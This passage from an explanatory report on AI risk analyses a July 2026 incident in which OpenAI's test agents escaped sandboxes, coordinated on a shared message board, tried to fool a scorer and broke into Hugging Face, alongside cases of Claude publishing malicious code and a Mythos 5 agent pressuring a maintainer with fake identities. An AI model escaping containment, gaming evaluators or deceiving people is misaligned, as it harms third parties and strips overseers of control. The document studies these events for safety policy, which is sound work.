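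The data also have weaknesses. A test result shows that an AI has a skill, but not how often criminals will use it. Incident reports rarely record whether AI played a part, and different sources give very different figures for the damage from attacks. The baseline will become harder to estimate as fewer attackers work without AI. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance says that adversaries already use AI to work faster, according to Science News' *How big a cybersecurity threat are the latest AI models, really?*. Simulated experts can't make up for the shortage of evidence, because they are AI models whose knowledge comes from the same incomplete records.

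With such weak data, adding detail can make an estimate worse while making it look more exact. Workshop participants warned of "a false sense of accuracy". A total of $320 million looks like a measurement even when an equally reasonable guess about one input would double it.

The participants' answer was to build several different models and compare them, as climate scientists do. If two models give different totals but both rank manual controls above better email filters, a water company can be more confident about what to buy first. But agreement is weaker evidence when the models share experts, tests or assumptions, since they may all be wrong in the same way.

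The estimates are hard to check against events because the worst disasters haven't happened. Smaller predictions are easier to check. Murray's team suggests predicting the results of trials in which beginners attempt hacking tasks with and without AI. One of its models also predicts a large rise in the number of extortion attacks per criminal group once AI can solve every task in BountyBench. Security companies should be able to see a rise that large, and the model would need revision if they didn't. SaferAI has not yet compared its estimates with records of real attacks.

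### Why not just ask for the total?

In the online discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a critic identified only as Fabien questions whether the calculation helps. He suspects experts would give better estimates if the modellers described an AI to them in detail and asked directly how much damage it would cause in a year. The experts could then allow for things the formula leaves out, such as governments intervening when losses become very high, or companies using the same AI to repair their own software first. Fabien thinks leaving out one such consideration could worsen the estimate more than all the careful work on the individual steps improves it.

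The modellers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and agree about them more often. They cite a textbook on expert judgement that refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996, in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates. They acknowledge that the studies are old and may not apply to AI, and that multiplying the narrow answers together may lose whatever accuracy the experts gained.

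Fabien doesn't count agreement on the narrow estimates as an advantage. If experts accept all of them but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the modellers' chosen formula only hides this. The modellers answer that people who give different totals may be imagining different attacks, and that narrow questions at least ensure everyone is estimating the same thing. But they concede that a variety of interpretations might be useful, because averaging over them could cover possibilities that any single scenario would miss.

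Their best argument is that a total doesn't show what produced it. An expert who says "$320 million" hasn't told a defender whether to prepare for more attacks or for more skilful ones. The detailed model shows which, and a reader who disagrees can change one number and see what difference it makes. This makes the model useful for choosing between defences even if its total is wrong, but it isn't a reason to believe the total.

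The modellers would like to try both approaches and use the direct answers to find where their detailed models are unrealistic, but they haven't had the time or money. To compare the approaches fairly, researchers would give two groups of experts the same description of an AI, ask one group to estimate the total and the other to estimate the parts, and check a year later which came closer to the recorded losses. They would have to cover many kinds of attack, since either group could be right about one by luck.

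## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to, and OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking someone without authorisation. The harm was nowhere near catastrophic, but investigators had an unusually detailed record of the attack, including more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' reasoning. People who argue about AI catastrophe can therefore compare their theories with the causes of a real event as well as its outcome.

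### The test and its missing safeguards

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can hack. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve secret data called a flag. The agents were told to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Some tasks are impossible because an attacker can't use the flaw. ExploitGym's creators think this is true of roughly 30 to 40 per cent of all the tasks, and there are 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests.

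OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. Each ran in its own sandbox, an isolated environment meant to cut it off from the internet and the other agents. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The agents also lacked two protections that OpenAI's coding products have: instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. Nobody monitored the agents' reasoning as they worked. The sandbox was therefore the main barrier, and some agents got out of it.

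OpenAI invited researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

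On 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same store of software packages, and left a note there asking for help. About 1,200 agents eventually found this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task.

The agents could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to get past this check, which OpenAI hadn't set up, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

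Roughly 700 agents took part. They started with Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the public internet. They had administrator-level access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after first running their own code on a Hugging Face server. They ran code on 41 production servers, took keys to other company services and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. Other companies download and run these, so tampering could have spread the harm far beyond Hugging Face.

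### How the companies found out

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, with the help of language models that sort through security alerts, and shut the agents out on 13 July. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still didn't know whose agents they were. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack code. They instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines.

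OpenAI discovered its role in the attack more or less by accident. On 19 July an alert led it to agents that were attacking its own systems. While cleaning up, its staff found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack, which was how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

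There had been earlier chances to notice. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Its technical report gives the dates:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | Agents in training were leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission | Agents continued to do both in June |
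| 27 June | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the package store | OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests that day and made the link to Hugging Face the next |

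Rebuilding the store erased the agents' messages but didn't change what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained that model while the earlier message board was in use. Within three days of the rebuild, agents had set up two new boards, and the agent that created the main one had no information about the other.

### What remains disputed

Early reports described the agents as students stealing an answer key, and OpenAI's technical report still describes them as looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The main motive was information about the scorer for about 60 and solutions for about 30, although the two were often hard to tell apart. An agent that studies its scorer is learning how to mislead whoever evaluates it, which is more worrying than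 copying answers.

Observers also disagreed about whether the agents recognised what they were doing. In the transcripts, the agents' reasoning often identified Hugging Face as off limits, and one agent justified going on with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This counts against Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. This fits the impression of Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira, who told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But no agent tried to alert a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it.

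The attack weakened early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Nobody has explained why, though Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents a day later, so it is hard to say how far the attack would have gone at full strength.

The investigation has limits. OpenAI chose the questions with the investigators, gave them six days on its premises and could remove non-public information from their report. It limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards in May and the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July. Nearly all the transcripts they saw dated from 7 July or later. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered some of the attackers, and they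 warn that these summaries may have been too charitable. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain actions that agents faked, though all the fakes the investigators found were small tests.

They praise OpenAI for being forthcoming. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a critic blames OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The critic wants investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. METR also wants a fuller inquiry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks it should establish, including whether particular training runs taught the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would remove it.

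### An early loss of control

The agents clearly acted against OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". For this to count as a loss of control, OpenAI must also have been unable to stop them promptly. That is less clear, because for most of the attack OpenAI didn't know it was happening. *On the Loose* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), calls the agents an early example of AI going rogue, but points out that the models never left OpenAI's computers, so somebody could have shut them down as a last resort.

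This may be little comfort. On 19 July, staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the first alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as access keys, from OpenAI's systems.

The best evidence for this reading comes from the research model's training. OpenAI reviewed this training and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a good score. As training went on, the model probed off-limits systems more often, and agents became much more likely to share data they weren't supposed to.

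Harder tasks made the behaviour worse. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of ExploitGym but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer.

However, fairly ordinary measures seem to have a large effect. OpenAI reran similar tests with the instructions and software from its products, and the model's tendency to break into other systems fell more than 100-fold in some cases. If the model had a fixed drive to escape, a few paragraphs of instructions shouldn't have such a large effect. But these are OpenAI's own preliminary results, and a 100-fold reduction from 700 agents would still leave seven. It took only one agent to find the credentials and post them for the others.

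People who see the attack as a loss of control mostly want better training and closer monitoring. OpenAI now plans to have software read the reasoning of all models that use tools and alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI thinks its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating. Although they worked hard to disguise their actions, they did little to hide their reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI tries not to train on it. A company that started punishing suspicious thoughts in training might lose this advantage.

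### A failure of basic engineering

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks headlines about rogue machines misrepresent the attack. She says OpenAI neglected "very basic engineering practices and accountability that could have perfectly prevented this incident". In her view, talk of autonomous machines is convenient for OpenAI because it shifts responsibility away from the company and makes its products look unstoppable.

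The table of missed warnings is strong evidence for her view. Two weeks before the attack, responders had traced suspicious activity to these tests but let the tests continue. OpenAI had also given agents in many tests the same password for the package store, which made it easy for them to leave each other messages. It resumed testing a day after rebuilding a system that its agents had taken over, before the leaders responsible for security incidents understood how important the message board was.

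"Perfectly prevented" is harder to defend. The agents found flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, and ordinary maintenance doesn't remove unknown flaws. But OpenAI could have prevented this attack without knowing about any of them, by copying the necessary software into each sandbox in advance and removing every route to the outside. Some tests would have become less convenient or impossible to run. Khlaaf's claim is right if she means that OpenAI should have accepted these limits on its tests.

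Her account leaves out why the agents attacked. Poor containment explains how hundreds of agents could get out, but not why so many carried on after identifying their actions as out of bounds. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them. This seems right, and the lack of full control makes OpenAI more responsible, because a company that knows its models may misbehave has more reason to contain them.

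Khlaaf's reading implies familiar safeguards: separate networks, separate passwords, only the access each task needs, and a named person with the duty to stop a test. Her emphasis on accountability also supports outside inspection, since OpenAI's own staff saw the warnings and judged them tolerable.

### A normal accident

FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents from time to time however well people run them. Such systems meet two conditions:

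- **Interactive complexity.** Parts of the system affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily see or understand.
- **Tight coupling.** One event follows another quickly and with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in.

Small faults can combine into an accident that operators don't understand until it is too late, but only in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, such as a nuclear plant. A university is complex, but there is plenty of time to sort things out if a lecture goes wrong. A dam can fail quickly, but engineers understand how its parts interact.

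OpenAI's tests were complex. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had trained the model to keep trying, and had separately trained its models to collaborate when they had a tool for it. The agents shared a package store, and they misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. None of these facts looks alarming alone, but together they led hundreds of agents to work jointly on cheating. Perrow warned that safety devices can cause accidents by adding new interactions. The package store was partly a safety measure, meant to let agents install software without contacting the public internet, but the agents used it to coordinate and as their main way out.

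How tight the coupling was depends on the timescale. The attack moved too fast for people. It went from a foothold on one server to control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, on a weekend. But more than six weeks passed between the warning in late May and the break-in. OpenAI paused its tests without difficulty in early July and could have left them paused. The danger was also visible, since responders had found the message board in June. Perrow thought most accidents have more ordinary causes, such as ignored warnings, and reserved the term "normal accident" for those that happen even though people try hard to be safe. By that standard, the three days of the attack look like a normal accident, and the six weeks before it look like the kind of failure Khlaaf describes.

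Perrow's theory also has a gap when applied to AI agents. The valves in a power station don't look for ways around each other, but these agents were actively searching for unplanned connections. Suppose 10,000 agents each have one chance in 10,000 of finding a dangerous one. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63 per cent,

and on a shared message board, one success is enough for all of them. The numbers are invented, but they show why a combination of faults too unlikely to worry a power company might be likely in a large test of AI agents.

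FAI recommends getting better at responding to accidents. It compares the attack with the Morris worm of November 1988, a student's experiment that got out of control and infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. Researchers who happened to know each other stopped it. CERT, the government-backed response team set up afterward, started with four part-time workers, and a wider network of such teams took well over a decade to build. FAI thinks that accidents that do little damage and have clear causes are valuable, and that banning risky experiments would do less good than preparing for their escape.

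Learning from accidents is a good policy only while the accidents stay small. Perrow did consider that society might prefer to live with some accidents, though FAI claims he didn't. He weighed each technology's potential for catastrophe against what society would lose by giving it up. He proposed to tolerate and improve some technologies, such as air travel, to restrict others, and to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

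His theory also suggests making the tests simpler and slower, with fewer agents at a time, no shared services and a pause between batches. OpenAI has simplified its test environment by removing the package store, but it is also complicating the system by adding many new detectors, alerts and layers of control.

### Where the readings agree

All three readings can be true of the same attack. Agents that stayed within their task would not have attacked Hugging Face, even if security flaws gave them a way out. Without those flaws, the agents could not have attacked it, whatever their training had taught them. The July attack would also not have happened if staff had ended the tests in June. According to CyberScoop's report on the technical findings, OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

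Explanations of the attack differ on what to expect after a company has fixed its obvious mistakes. Khlaaf's account implies that careful engineering would be enough. Someone who follows Perrow expects further accidents in any system this complicated, and someone worried about loss of control expects better models to find whatever gaps are left. A single attack on a company that had ignored several warnings can't settle this. A similar attack on a well-run laboratory would count heavily against Khlaaf's account, and several years of large tests without one would support it.

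### Other agents, different causes

OpenAI's own timeline casts doubt on its claim that the attack resulted from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Agents had set up message boards in May and June as well as July, and some of the agents that broke into OpenAI's systems on 19 July ran on a third model.

Other organisations have reported similar behaviour. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reviews several cases. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had left the connection on by mistake. In one run, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on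 15 strangers' computers. Claude had reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then concluded that the environment was staged.

AISI's tests, mentioned earlier, are harder to blame on a broken sandbox, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and invented fake online identities to put pressure on the person who maintained it. He or she refused. (IST counts 17 unsanctioned actions in these tests, 15 of them by Mythos 5, slightly fewer than other reports.)

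The cases had similar outcomes but different causes. Khlaaf's reading fits Anthropic's runs well, since a correct network setting would have prevented them. It fits AISI's case poorly, because the agent chose to deceive even though there was no barrier to break. OpenAI's agents, unlike Anthropic's, didn't mistake the real world for a simulation.

IST identifies three conditions that all these cases share: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was some route to the internet. The list is useful for deciding what to change, but it comes only from tests that went wrong. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so the same conditions may often be present without trouble. IST's cases involve models from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. This may be because only their models are capable enough, or because people examined only those models. The review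 contains no case from Google or Meta, so it is not evidence about their models either way.

### What people had said beforehand

In December 2025 Mohamed El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* examined the mechanisms behind *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It reported that nobody had yet observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment that resists correction. The attack seven months later doesn't clearly refute this. The agents planned together for days, which is a step towards strategic behaviour, but they didn't improve themselves, and ordinary instructions seem to correct much of the problem. El Louadi looked for the causes of a takeover by superintelligence, and this attack required none of them. It came from rewards for cheating, trained persistence and impossible tasks, so the absence of the feared mechanisms was not a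 sign of safety.

IST did better on causes. In April and June 2025 it ran tabletop exercises about a loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI systems could do. OpenAI's missed warnings fit that conclusion closely. But players in such an exercise start by assuming that an AI is out of control, so they can learn how people would respond, but not how likely the event is or why the AI would misbehave. IST rates the 2026 incidents at Level 2 on its scale of loss of control, which runs from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (fundamental collapse of control). The title of its review claims to have known what would happen, which is more than the exercises justify.

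*AI 2027* described an AI that learns to look good to its makers instead of doing what they want. OpenAI's agents did something close to this when they tried to make their flags look honestly earned. *AI 2027* also predicted that AI would become good at hacking early. In its story, though, Chinese spies commit the famous theft, and the dangerous AI has lasting goals of its own. Wijk and colleagues found agents trying to pass a test and to help other agents pass it, with no sign of a plan for afterwards.

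*AI 2027* also treats readable reasoning as a major source of hope. OpenAI's agents reasoned in English and were often completely frank, which is why investigators could reconstruct so much of what happened. This didn't prevent the attack, because nobody was reading the reasoning at the time. Cotra, one of the investigators, says in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a "major warning shot" and might be the last one we get.

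FAI reports that Soares called the attack "GPT's first felony". He and Yudkowsky had argued that any system able to finish long and difficult projects will keep pursuing its goal when it meets obstacles. OpenAI's evidence about difficulty and persistence supports this part of their argument better than any earlier case in the debate. The attack doesn't support their claim that a superintelligence would win, since Hugging Face noticed it, locked the agents out and rebuilt its systems.

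Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that such systems will resist being switched off seems to conflict with what the agents did. Agents on the message board repeatedly volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, so that others could learn how to cheat. One volunteer accepted "permadeath" when another agent asked it to. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that an agent protects itself only as a means to its goal, and that these agents had adopted the group's goal. Many also had little to lose, because they thought they had already ruined their own chance of passing. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by offering agents the same experiment when they still have a good chance of passing, and again when no other agent would benefit.

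## Should safety effort go first to near-term systems?

Separate passwords, live monitoring and someone with a duty to end the test might have stopped the July attack, and none of these measures requires a theory of superintelligence. Many people conclude that researchers, donors and lawmakers should deal first with AI systems that exist or that engineers could soon build. Their opponents think this would delay work on the largest danger until too little time remains.

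The case for near-term priority has four premises:

1. Serious harm from near-term systems is likelier than harm from a superintelligence, and will come sooner.
2. Real systems fail in ways that people can observe, so researchers find out when they are wrong.
3. Researchers can test a remedy on a system that exists.
4. The work transfers, meaning that it also reduces the danger from later, more capable systems.

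The first premise settles little by itself, because severity matters as well as likelihood. A town may be right to spend more on preventing a dam burst than on preventing minor floods, even though minor floods are more likely. The second and third premises are reasons to think that an hour of near-term work achieves more. The fourth matters most, because anyone who accepts it can put near-term systems first and still believe that superintelligence is the greater danger.

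### A robot that cleans offices

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave this way of working its best-known research agenda. They thought that talk of extreme scenarios had become needlessly speculative, and that researchers would get further by studying accidents in ordinary machine learning. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

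- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** Its makers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** Nobody can check everything it throws away, so it has to learn from occasional feedback that a stray phone isn't rubbish.
- **Safe exploration.** It should try out different ways of mopping, but never a wet mop in an electrical socket.
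- **Distributional shift.** Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

The robot doesn't need to be clever to have these faults, and much more capable systems could have them too. Amodei and colleagues therefore expected the research to help with both short-term and long-term risks. Their list is still relevant. Ten years later, for example, OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool a scorer, which is a form of reward hacking.

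*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the five problems with real failures. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software failed to identify her as she crossed the road, and the operator, who was supposed to step in, was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check afterwards whether operators were paying attention, but rarely did. American accident investigators attributed the crash to an "inadequate safety culture".

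In another case, a cancer hospital in Texas spent $62 million over five years on an adviser built with IBM's Watson. Privacy laws kept the system from learning from patients' records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, and doctors revised their guidelines for treating that disease. Results from four patients were not enough to change Watson's recommendations. The hospital ended the project before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient.

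These cases support the second premise, since nobody would have learned about Uber's neglected checks from the cleaning robot example. They also complicate the fourth, because Raji and Dobbe traced the failures largely to organisations and to how people used the technology. Research that improves only the algorithm may therefore not prevent the next accident. Better management might carry over to later systems more easily than a better algorithm, because a company needs somebody with the authority to stop a test whatever it is testing.

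### Assuming that the future resembles the present

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 paper, gave another reason that November for starting with known methods. He thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that people would build AGI by enlarging existing learning systems, without any new idea about how intelligence works. They would probably train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for measurable results, but nobody knew how to reward a system for doing what people really want.

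His example is a company that software runs for profit. While such companies are weak, the law can keep them honest. If they became much more capable than their owners and the police, they might extort money from people or manipulate governments, because that would be profitable too.

Christiano put a limit on what safety researchers could gain by waiting until it is clear what powerful AI looks like, as a sceptic might prefer. If several designs are possible and the most likely one has a probability p of being built, there is a chance p that work on it now will fit. Knowing the answer in advance would therefore make the work at most 1/p times as effective, so at most four times as effective if p is 25 per cent. Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as valuable if powerful AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later, so it made sense to start at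 once. His bet on the design looks good so far, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model whose training had rewarded it for results, including some that it got by cheating.

Christiano's argument isn't a reason to prioritize present harms, though. Research that uses today's models as stand-ins for future ones may do nothing for a patient whose hospital has bad software. That research and fixing the software are both "near-term" work, but the first premise, about which harms are likelier, is a reason only for fixing the software.

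Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, went further in 2022 with what he called *nearcasting*. A nearcast asks what people should do if AI that greatly speeds up science arrived in a world much like the present one. In Karnofsky's version, an invented company called Magma expects to build such an AI within about a year. Magma trains its models by rewarding behaviour that people approve of, and it could delay a release by 6 to 24 months for safety without a competitor overtaking it.

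Karnofsky gives three reasons for nearcasting. A nearcast gives people a starting point for asking how the real future will differ. It covers the cases in which AI arrives soonest and leaves the least time to think. And if people repeat it every few years, they can see how their conclusions change and perhaps learn from that. He doesn't consider this even a good way of getting feedback, since nobody finds out whether the advice would have worked. But some of the assumptions can be checked. The AI Futures Project estimates that the top American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals in 2025, so Magma's assumed lead of 6 to 24 months already looks generous.

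### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor arrive at near-term priority by another route. They don't expect superintelligence soon, and they want policies that would still be useful if they turned out to be wrong. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they sort these policies into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
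- building the ability to respond, through research money, expertise in government and openness from AI developers;
- direct defences, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading AI widely, through open models, competition and several regulators instead of one.

The first three groups should help whatever happens. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the fourth might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still pursue it, but cautiously, and would change course if the evidence changed.

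Safety work aimed at superintelligence can also worsen other dangers. Licences and bans on open models might help contain a superintelligence, but they would leave everyone depending on a few companies' models. A flaw in one model would then be present almost everywhere, like the flaws in Microsoft Windows that let worms spread in the 2000s.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change the economy slowly, but thinks its dangers may justify extraordinary measures, such as governments stopping companies from selling a model. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against criminals, who don't have to wait for large organisations to change their habits. But they think openly available models are only months behind the best ones,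 so restrictions would delay criminals by only months. Free programs have been able to find software flaws far faster than people for years, and defenders got more use out of them than attackers did. For biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, because these measures help whether or not the attacker has used AI.

The main weakness of resilience is that somebody has to fund and organise it. Legislatures, agencies and thousands of hospitals and utilities have to work together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this kind of work. By May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as auditing and transparency.

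### When a weak system misleads

Someone who wants to prioritize superintelligence can accept that near-term harms are more likely and easier to study. They mainly object to the fourth premise.

Some failures occur only in capable systems. Amodei and colleagues noted that an agent may have to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way. Similarly, a model that can't tell a test from real use can't choose to misbehave only in real use. Years of good results from such models would therefore be almost no evidence about what happens once models can tell the difference.

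Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations make new technology prove itself in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. If a robot asked to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it something important to do. This should weed out systems that misunderstand instructions, but it is less likely to catch a system that understands exactly what its examiners want to see. It also doesn't protect anyone from an AI that its makers are still testing, and OpenAI's agents got out during testing.

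A remedy can also work in near-term systems for reasons that don't hold in later ones. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggests penalising an agent for having too much influence over its surroundings. A standard measure of influence is how much information the agent's choices carry about what happens next. If an agent can only press a button or leave it alone, this measure can't exceed one bit, even if the button cuts off power to a million homes. A robot with this penalty might pass every test in an office, where no button has a large effect. A power company that relied on those results would be worse off than one that knew it had no remedy.

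Karnofsky is fairly hopeful about AI of roughly human ability, but he expects several current methods to weaken once AI surpasses that level. Human judges will find it harder to tell which of two debating AIs is right, and testers will find it harder to set traps that the AI doesn't recognize as tests. A more capable AI trained on readings of its own internal states may also learn to manipulate those readings.

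Remedies may also take a long time to develop. Suppose, for illustration, that a remedy takes ten years and clear signs of danger appear four years before the disaster. A society that waits for those signs before starting work will finish six years after the disaster. The network of computer emergency teams that followed the Morris worm took more than ten years to build, even though people already understood the danger.

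Finally, the stakes differ because a disaster that kills a million people leaves more than 8 billion to recover and learn from it, whereas extinction leaves nobody. The difference is far larger if future generations count as well.

Some people try to avoid the question of transfer by focusing on human failings instead. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the argument from human frailty. It holds that AI becomes an existential threat only through failings such as haste, greed or carelessness, which we have good reasons to correct anyway, so superintelligence needs little work of its own. The alerts that OpenAI's staff failed to act on show why this argument is attractive.

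Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every possible mistake counts as a human failing, the claim is trivially true and doesn't help anyone decide what to correct. People would still have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. For example, a company that has never considered that an AI might hide its aims will train its staff to look only for open misbehaviour.

### Do safety methods carry over to stronger models?

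Researchers can partly test the fourth premise by checking whether a method keeps working as models improve. The results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed.

In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied a scheme in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for the next. If this works, nobody has to find a safety method today that would hold for a superintelligence, because each generation only has to handle its successor. The team had language models of different strengths play four games that resemble oversight, and used the results to calculate how often the scheme would succeed. When the final system was rated 400 points above the first checker, the scheme would succeed 52 per cent of the time if the stronger AI had to argue its case in a debate, but only about 10 per cent of the time if it was trying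 to hide a flaw in computer code. In chess, a 400-point gap means the weaker player scores about nine points in a hundred games. The success rates were lower for larger gaps.

These are simple games, and the relay is a calculation, so the percentages don't predict what would happen at an AI company. The difference between the games is more informative because it shows that whether oversight transfers depends a great deal on what people ask the weaker AI to check. The claim that "safety work transfers" is therefore too general to be true or false.

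Also in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. In tests unlike those in its training, covert misbehaviour fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent of cases. But models also behave better when they recognise a test, and after the training o3 mentioned more often that it might be in one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising tests, which would not help in real use. Models are also likely to get better at recognising tests as they improve.

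Another OpenAI team, under Bowen Baker, found that a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating at programming tasks by reading its reasoning. This is a good sign for transfer, since the checker can be less capable than the model it checks. But when the team trained the stronger model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning it, and the method no longer carried over.

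The best evidence from 2026 comes from OpenAI's reruns after the July attack. In those reruns, precautions from its existing products sharply reduced break-ins by the unreleased research model. However, that model was much closer to OpenAI's products than a superintelligence would be to today's AI. The reruns give some support for expecting precautions to carry over from one generation of AI to the next, but much less for expecting them to carry over across ten generations.

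### An invented allocation

With some made-up numbers, we can see how much depends on transfer. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a near-term system causes a disaster that kills a million people. One unit of effort (say, a year of a small team's work) reduces that chance by a hundredth of itself, from 5 to 4.95 per cent. The expected number of lives it saves is

0.05 × 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 500.

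Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills all 8 billion people. That problem is much harder, so a unit of effort reduces the chance by only a thousandth of 1 per cent of itself:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 800.

Work on superintelligence saves more lives, even though a disaster from superintelligence is less likely and the work reduces that risk a thousand times less. Now suppose that near-term work also brings half the benefit of work on superintelligence. Near-term work then saves 500 + 400 = 900 lives, more than the 800 saved by work on superintelligence.

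The order can easily change again:

| Assumption | Near-term work | Work on superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No transfer | 500 | 800 |
| Half the benefit transfers | 900 | 800 |
| Half transfers, and the chance of extinction is 10% | 4,500 | 8,000 |
| Half transfers, but work on superintelligence achieves a tenth as much | 540 | 80 |
| Half transfers in both directions | 900 | 1,050 |
| Near-term fixes mislead people, undoing 20% of the benefit | 340 | 800 |

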